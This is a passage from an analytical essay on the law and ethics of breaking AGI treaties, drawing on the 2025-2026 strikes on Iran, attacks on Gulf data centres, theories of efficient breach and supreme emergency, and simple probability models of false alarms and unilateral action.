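The reaction in June 2025 was much weaker. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and American aircraft and missiles hit nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) described the American strikes as collective self-defence, but also as advancing American interests in "eliminating Iran's nuclear programme". Euronews' *US defends strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at UNSC* reported that Russia and China condemned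 the strikes. Britain told the Security Council that Iran's programme was a serious threat and that British forces had not taken part, but avoided saying whether the strikes were legal.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a far larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations said the attacks were meant to protect American forces, allies and shipping, and that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures. The State Department's April memo relied mainly on the claim that an armed conflict with Iran had never ended, so Washington did not have to show that a new attack was imminent.

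Just Security answers that Trump himself had declared the June war over, and that the memo confuses the rules for fighting a war with the rules for starting one. Omani mediators expected talks to continue the following week. DAWN (2026), an advocacy group, argues that a military build-up lasting weeks could not satisfy the Caroline test. These critics seem right, because if a past exchange of fire let a state attack whenever it judged that talks had failed, Article 51 would restrain very few rivals.

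Even so, governments were divided. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and China condemned only the American and Israeli strikes, while others mainly criticised Iran, which had hit back at targets in the Gulf states. According to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not participated. The American veto made any binding resolution very unlikely.

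Preventive war is still unlawful. Customary international law changes when states act in the belief that the law allows what they are doing, and the United States did not claim a right of prevention even for itself. Its argument that it was continuing an existing armed conflict would not justify attacking China, because the two countries are not in one. But an attacker can expect milder consequences for breaking the rule than in 1981, at least if it is a superpower attacking an unpopular government.

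The strikes clearly did great damage. IAEA head Rafael Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But nobody outside Iran can say what remains. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 inspectors still could not locate or verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Before June 2025, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily.

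Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the first attack began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes.

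An attack on an AI project could undermine an AI treaty in the same way. A government that had given inspectors a register of its chips, and then lost its data centres to missiles, would not hand over another register. It would also find it easier than Iran to hide what survived, because uranium is heavy, radioactive and slow to replace, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy before an attack. A rival with an AI project might also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq nor Iran had.

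### When a data centre becomes a target

Missiles and drones have already hit data centres, though not to stop AGI. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's facilities in the Gulf. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that the damage disrupted banking, payments, transport and food deliveries in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks came amid claims that commercial cloud services were supporting American AI targeting.

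Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, whoever started it. A data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must do everything feasible to check this beforehand, treat the building as civilian if doubt remains, and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Buzatu finds no public evidence that the Amazon sites were being used for military work, and notes that outsiders can hardly tell what a cloud data centre is processing at a given moment.

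A company's AGI project would raise the same doubt. The project might one day transform its country's armed forces, but a vague or speculative military advantage does not make a building a legitimate target. The site might also be running hospital software. Buzatu wants governments to separate military computing from civilian clouds, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest AI data centres far from cities. Both measures would save lives in an attack, but they would also make governments more willing to consider one. A government that expected an attack might therefore prefer to keep its most important chips among hospitals and banks.

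## When would breaking an agreement be justified?

An unlawful act can be defensible, as an independent commission found when it judged NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia illegal but legitimate. Leaving a treaty lawfully can also be a terrible decision, because a state that gives proper notice and then races endangers everyone as much as one that breaks the treaty to race. The breaches of an AGI agreement that are easiest to defend are small, reversible and leave the limits on AI in place. Restarting a race because of one intelligence report is very hard to defend, even for a government with good reason to fear its rival.

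### Paying to break a promise

In *Efficient Breach of International Law* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes defend some breaches on economic grounds. They argue that international law has no moral force of its own and that states should obey it only where doing so makes people better off. They borrow the idea of "efficient breach" from contract law. If keeping a promise would hurt one party more than it would help the other, the first party can break it, compensate the other for the loss and still come out ahead. Europe, for example, kept its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle for years after the WTO ruled against it, and accepted trade retaliation as a result. Posner and Sykes think this may have been the best outcome if the ban mattered more to European governments than the lost sales mattered to the exporters.

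They also defend breaking a promise in order to punish a party that cheats, since many treaties have no other means of enforcement. As with the compliance condition, the punishment should be larger if cheating is hard to detect.

Efficient breach requires that the victim can be compensated, which is impossible for the central promise of an AGI treaty. Trade concessions can roughly make up for lost beef exports, but nobody could compensate a country for permanent domination, or anyone for human extinction. Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, explains that remedies meant to deter every breach must take away whatever the violator gained, while remedies that permit efficient breach need only cover the victim's loss. A limit on training calls for deterrence. Compensation makes more sense for lesser duties, such as promises about trade. Posner and Sykes acknowledge that no central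 authority sets a price for preventive war, and that confining it to the cases where it would do good is an unsolved problem.

Their article also contains a good argument for keeping promises when doing so is burdensome. They note that governments sometimes sign treaties to limit their own future choices. A government that expects to give in to a failing industry's demands for protection can promise other countries in advance that it won't. Keeping that promise will seem most burdensome in the situation it was made for. An AI pause is similar, because both governments know they will be tempted to drop it when a breakthrough seems close. If either would drop it then, the other has little reason to rely on it. The burden of compliance therefore can't justify a breach by itself. A government would need a further reason, such as a rival's cheating or evidence that the agreement now increases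 the danger it was meant to reduce.

Posner and Sykes add that leaving an agreement is more harmful when the other side has already made sacrifices. If two countries agree to build a power plant and one finishes its half, the other can't fairly walk away. A country that had dismantled its chips under an AI treaty would be like the one that finished its half, so the party that had complied most faithfully would lose the most from a breach.

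### When survival is at stake

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer asked whether Britain, when it stood almost alone against the Nazis, could justify bombing German cities, a much worse act than breaking a treaty. He concluded, hesitantly, that it could for a time, because it faced a "supreme emergency", a danger both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes his later view that leaders may not do such things to avert "anything less than communal death". Walzer thinks leaders remain guilty of a wrong even when such acts are justified.

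If survival can excuse killing civilians, it can presumably excuse breaking a treaty. But a secret AI project fits Walzer's test badly, because nobody can say how close it is to becoming dangerous. Walzer also requires that the response not cause a greater disaster. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. A government couldn't make a comparable calculation before restarting its own superintelligence project.

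*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* also considers the possibility that rivals can claim the same excuse. China's leaders might regard the end of Communist Party rule as the death of their community, and so treat an American lead in AI as an emergency. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, would allow the exception only for a narrower class of "moral disasters", such as the extermination of a people. That seems better suited to AI, because it would cover a serious risk of extinction but not the loss of a favourable balance of power.

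Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends the concern with survival to civilisation as a whole. Bostrom, a philosopher who also co-wrote the racing model, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, such devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes and solve global problems together, and some people would use almost any weapon. Much stronger policing and global governance could protect a vulnerable world.

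If AGI is what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, respect for sovereignty and older treaties looks much less important than stopping it. But Bostrom doesn't claim to know that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he warns that the powers of surveillance and control needed to stop such a technology could also entrench a tyranny. His argument also doesn't favour breaking AI agreements in particular. On his account, the world is in danger because states can't reliably govern dangerous technology together, and each broken agreement would make that harder. A government would therefore have much better reasons to override a trade rule that obstructs an AI treaty than to abandon the AI treaty itself.

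### Striking first and answering for it

Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN official, thinks the traditional law on anticipatory force is too strict and President George W. Bush's doctrine far too loose. He proposes four standards, which a Cato Institute review quotes from his book. Lethality is the likely loss of life if nobody removes the threat, and likelihood is the chance that the threat will materialise. Legitimacy covers proportionality, necessity and careful deliberation. Legality concerns whether the other side has broken the law and how closely the response can follow it, as Doyle explained in a debate recorded in Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008).

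Doyle also wants a set procedure, in which a president would take the evidence to Congress and then to the Security Council. If a veto wrongly blocked action, the president would return to Congress, try diplomacy once more, act as narrowly as possible, and then face a national and an international inquiry. Doyle thinks the American blockade during the Cuban missile crisis was justified, but an invasion of Cuba would not have been. He thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq was unjustified because sanctions were already working.

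Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, replied that a flat ban would be safer. A driver who runs a red light to save a bus full of children can plead necessity afterwards, but the law shouldn't give drivers permission in advance. Koh argued that people who know they are breaking a rule do it rarely and stop quickly. He also argued that standards are easy to bend. After three days of meetings with Kim Jong Il in 2000, he thought a clever lawyer could have made a case for attacking North Korea that met all four of Doyle's standards. Doyle answered that he would rather have a president who must argue the case beforehand than one who acts and explains later.

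An AI treaty could use both ideas. As Doyle would prefer, it could list small steps a party may take after presenting its evidence, such as suspending a rival's inspectors. But Koh has the better argument about resuming forbidden training, because any standard loose enough to permit a justified rush to AGI would probably permit many unjustified ones. The government that wanted to rush would also be the one applying the standard. Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* points out that the reasoning behind the Bush doctrine could have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they got nuclear weapons.

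The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts most of Doyle's scheme but thinks it leaves out whether the people who would suffer have done anything to deserve it. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan (2007) imagines a government secretly planning an aggressive war while its soldiers, who know nothing of the plan, train on their bases. The leaders have made themselves liable to attack by planning a crime, as conspirators do in domestic law. The soldiers are a harder case, but McMahan tentatively argues that they share liability because they chose to put themselves under orders.

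By this reasoning, a government that secretly gathers chips in breach of a treaty is no longer innocent, even before it trains anything. A country that never signed the treaty hasn't broken that promise. Whatever a government has done, a technician in a data centre there may not know what the chips are training, and the people using hospital software that runs in the data centre haven't threatened anyone.

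Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, focus on penalising governments for bad judgement. A state that wanted to use preventive force would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. It would face penalties if the review found that it had been wrong, as would states that had blocked action if the danger proved real. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so it could put assets in escrow beforehand, as was done in the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. If the Security Council refused to authorise force, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would apply similar rules.

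The proposal has critics. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes the claim that preventive force can be justified, and Banta (2018) criticises both this proposal and Doyle's by considering what follows a preventive war. Penalising a state after it acted would also be useless if it had gained a decisive advantage through AGI. But the idea works well for lesser disputes. A government that vetoed an inspection and was later caught cheating could lose its veto for several years, and one that made a false accusation could forfeit money or some of its inspection rights.

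### What the arguments have in common

These works are mostly about war or trade, and none offers a test for breaking an AI treaty. But together, their arguments suggest seven conditions.

| Condition | What it means for an AGI agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Grave danger | A serious risk of catastrophe or permanent domination, beyond losing a commercial lead |
| Strong evidence | Independent signs of a violation, or of a danger the agreement can't handle |
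| No lesser remedy | Inspection, public accusation and limited penalties have failed or would come too late |
| Less racing | The breach is more likely to slow dangerous AI development than to speed it up |
| Limited scope | The state breaks only the rule it has to and harms as few outsiders as possible |
| Outside review | Someone with no stake in the race examines the evidence |
| A path back | The state says in advance what would make it comply again |

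Grave danger is the easiest condition to meet. Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. But grave danger is a much stronger reason for a chip ban than for a second AGI project, which would add to the danger.

For AGI, the most important condition for a justified breach is probably that it leads to less racing, and this is also the condition governments would most like to assume they had met. Posner and Sykes observe that retaliation in trade can be too tempting because politicians enjoy protecting their own industries. A government that had always wanted to race would find a rival's cheating just as convenient an excuse. Returning to the agreement is also unusually difficult, since researchers can't forget what they learned during a forbidden training run.

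Walzer requires the danger to be imminent. McMahan thinks it is enough that a state can avert a distant threat now and won't be able to later. McMahan's standard suits AI better because the warning may come long before the harm. Theorists also disagree about whose welfare counts. Walzer is concerned with the survival of a particular community, whereas Buchanan and Keohane start from the rights of all people. An American breach that made Americans slightly safer and everyone else much less safe might pass Walzer's test but would fail Buchanan and Keohane's. Their wider test is hard to reject for a technology that could kill people everywhere.

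### How often would an alarm be true?

Suppose 10% of rival states are cheating, and an intelligence service flags 80% of the cheats but also 10% of the states that comply. Of 1,000 rivals, 100 would be cheating, and the service would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 90 of the 900 that comply. Only 80 of the 170 flagged states, or 47%, would be cheating, so a government that broke its promise whenever a rival was flagged would be wrong more often than right.

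The result depends heavily on how common cheating is to begin with.

| Share of rivals cheating | Alarms that are true | True if a second, independent source agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

The figures in the last column depend on the second source being as accurate as the first and making its mistakes independently. Two agencies studying the same satellite pictures would probably make the same mistake. An inspection would be a much better second source. Refusing an inspection is also evidence of cheating, but weaker, since a compliant state may want to protect its secrets. If 90% of cheats and 30% of compliant states would refuse, an alarm followed by a refusal is correct about 73% of the time.

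How sure a government needs to be of a violation before it acts depends on what it plans to do. If F is the harm done by acting on a false alarm and M is the harm done by ignoring a true one, acting is better, on average, when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds F/(F + M). That threshold is 10% if ignoring a real violation is nine times worse than acting on a false alarm, and 50% if they are equally bad.

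Demanding an inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so weak evidence can justify it. Resuming AGI development might start the race the treaty was meant to prevent, so the harm from acting on a false suspicion (F) could be about as large as the harm from missing a real threat (M). In that case, a 47% chance that the suspicion is right would not be enough. Koh mentioned the "one percent doctrine", the journalist Ron Suskind's name for the Bush administration's habit of treating a 1% chance of attack as a certainty. The doctrine could make sense only if missing a real threat were at least 99 times worse than acting on a false one.

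### When anyone may act, the most alarmed decides

These calculations concern one government, but mistakes become much more likely if many governments may act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several well-meaning parties judge whether an action would do good, each makes some errors. If any of them can act alone, the action goes ahead whenever the most enthusiastic one favours it, and that party is likely to have overestimated its value.

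The MIRI draft's clause on protective actions lets any party act alone, so the risk of mistaken sabotage rises with the number of states watching. Suppose five states are watching a harmless data centre, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must be sabotaged. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten states it is 65%. If action required three of the five to agree, the chance would fall below 1%.

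Giving every state a veto creates the opposite problem, because the least alarmed state then decides. If a project is dangerous and each of five states has an independent 20% chance of wrongly blocking action, the group fails to act 67% of the time. A majority or two-thirds vote is less vulnerable to both kinds of mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when there is no vote, a party tempted to act alone should share its evidence and take into account that others with similar aims have held back.

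The curse is also a reason to have an AI treaty. Without one, the state or company least worried about losing control of superintelligence is the most likely to build it. If governments had a right to break the treaty whenever they judged this to be safe, the most optimistic government would again decide whether to build it.

### Leaving a weak agreement for a stronger one

Suppose the United States and China belong to a treaty that caps training runs, but better algorithms have made the cap too high. The United States wants a stronger treaty that also restricts research, but several members are stalling, so it considers leaving to force a decision.

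In most cases, a state that wants a stronger treaty wouldn't need to break the weaker one. It can observe stricter limits than the treaty requires, or sign a second treaty with like-minded states while staying in the first. Leaving helps only if it makes the stronger agreement considerably more likely. Suppose the weak treaty removes 30% of the danger and the strong one would remove 80%. If the United States stays and has a 20% chance of getting the strong treaty, on average it removes 40% of the danger (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30). If it leaves and the talks fail, none of the danger is removed, so leaving is better only if the talks have more than a 50% chance of success. That seems optimistic, since the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal was also supposed to lead to a better agreement and didn't.

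A breach is easier to defend if a rule in the old treaty obstructs a new, stricter treaty, for instance by forbidding members from sharing inspection records with outsiders who want to join the new one. Posner and Sykes give a precedent for changing the law by breaking it. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf, which the law probably didn't allow. Other countries copied the claim instead of protesting, and it became the accepted rule. An American government that disclosed the records, kept to the old training limits and invited others to do the same would have a fairly good case, but its case would be poor if it also used the breach to train a larger model.

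### Abandoning a pause because a rival is cheating

The temptation is much stronger if both countries have paused and one seems to be cheating. Suppose that any country that builds AGI has a 10% chance of losing control of it, with disastrous results, and otherwise dominates the others. If two countries race, assume that both build AGI, that their risks of losing control are independent, and that each is equally likely to dominate if neither loses control. Assume also that a rival that had been complying would start racing if the other country resumed. The table shows the results for the country deciding whether to resume.

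| What it knows | Its choice | Chance of disaster | Chance the rival dominates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rival is certainly cheating | Stay paused | 10% | 90% |
| The rival is certainly cheating | Resume | 19% | 41% |
| One alarm, 47% likely to be true | Stay paused | 5% | 42% |
| One alarm, 47% likely to be true | Resume | 19% | 41% |

If a rival is certainly cheating, resuming development nearly doubles the risk of disaster but more than halves the risk of domination. Many governments would accept that trade-off, and they would not be irrational to do so. But after a single alarm, resuming roughly quadruples the risk of disaster and barely changes the risk of domination, because it gives a reason to race to a rival that was probably complying.

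The numbers are invented and leave out a good deal. Haste would probably push the risk of losing control above 10%, which makes resuming look worse. The table also omits what a country could do while staying paused, such as publishing its evidence, demanding an inspection by a fixed date, suspending the rival's inspectors and asking allies to cut off chip supplies. The country may have time for these steps if it was ahead when the pause began. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

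If the evidence that a rival was breaking the agreement became overwhelming and everything else had failed, a government might be justified in resuming limited development. It would have to say how far it would go and promise to stop once inspectors had shut down the rival's project. Finding several hundred hidden chips wouldn't justify an unlimited race to superintelligence.

### Denying chips to an outsider

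An alliance that refused to sell AI chips to Brazil because Brazil wouldn't join an AI treaty might break its trade promises, but this would be the easiest of the three cases to justify. The alliance would keep its own limits on AI, injure nobody physically and be able to lift the ban within days. The ban could also do a lot to prevent racing. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country or company would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

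The main objection is McMahan's, since Brazil has broken no promise and may want the chips for banks and hospitals. But refusing to sell Brazil chips is very different from attacking it, and the alliance could compensate Brazil in a way that nobody could compensate the victims of a lost AGI race. It could give Brazilian companies access to permitted AI systems at monitored sites, or sell them chips on condition that inspectors can check how they are used. Efficient breach works fairly well here because the harm is mostly commercial and the alliance can compensate Brazil for it.

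The ban is justified only if the alliance also restrains itself. If American companies kept training larger models while Washington denied Brazil the means to compete, the ban would protect the leaders' position without slowing the race between them. The alliance should also let an outside body review the ban, offer Brazil the same terms as other members, and end the restrictions when Brazil accepts inspection. A commercial ban on these terms can be justified with much weaker evidence than sabotage, because a mistaken ban would cost Brazil money that the alliance could repay.

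### Does an alliance add legitimacy or only power?

A chip ban depends heavily on allies, since the United States can't control the supply chain without the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. Whether allies also make a breach more legitimate depends on whether they can refuse to take part. Koh, who worked in the State Department during the Kosovo war, said Washington had to persuade its NATO partners before they could bomb together. He considered this an external check that a state acting alone doesn't face. The Center for American Progress argues for making this a regular practice, with democracies taking responsibility when a few states block the Security Council.

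Allies reduce mistakes only if they judge the evidence for themselves. The calculation in which three of five states had to agree assumed that their errors were independent. If all five rely on one American intelligence report, their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence, though it may look impressive. Allies that depend on others for chips may also agree just to protect their supply.

The leaders of a coalition of democracies answer to their own voters and can easily discount the harm they do to foreigners. China and Russia would also probably see the coalition as a military alliance against them, a danger that made Buchanan and Keohane sceptical of their own earlier proposal. They later preferred arrangements in which a state agrees in advance to let chosen partners intervene. Members of an AI treaty could similarly consent in advance to specific penalties, decided by a panel that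 included countries outside both camps. Confirmation that China had cheated would be far more persuasive from India or Brazil than from Britain. A finding against the United States would also be far more persuasive if it came from a panel that Washington had agreed to respect.

### What a breach does to the next agreement

Posner and Sykes doubt that a breach does much harm to the reputation of an open democracy. Other governments can read American laws and listen to American officials, so they don't need to infer future behaviour from one violation. Posner and Sykes argue that a state can remain trustworthy in other circumstances if it explains why it is breaking a rule. But other scholars cited by Brewster (2013) argue that when an international tribunal finds a violation, the state's reputation suffers and it has more difficulty joining later agreements.

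Openness may not help the United States as much as Posner and Sykes suggest. If Chinese officials can see that American lawyers regard treaties as promises to perform or pay, they will plan accordingly. In the version of the stag hunt where a state loses heavily if it alone holds back, it will hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too. A breach that reduced Beijing's confidence from 80% to 70% could therefore make a later pause impossible, even if both governments still wanted one.

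The reason for a breach matters if others can check it. A state that exposed a real violation, responded narrowly and then returned to compliance might make the next treaty stronger, because potential cheats would expect a response. A false accusation would make the next treaty weaker. Buchanan and Keohane wrote that if the United States could not show good evidence of the weapons it had invaded Iraq to destroy, future claims of this kind would be even harder to believe. A government that broke an AI agreement over a violation that turned out not to exist would also struggle to be believed when it later found a real one.
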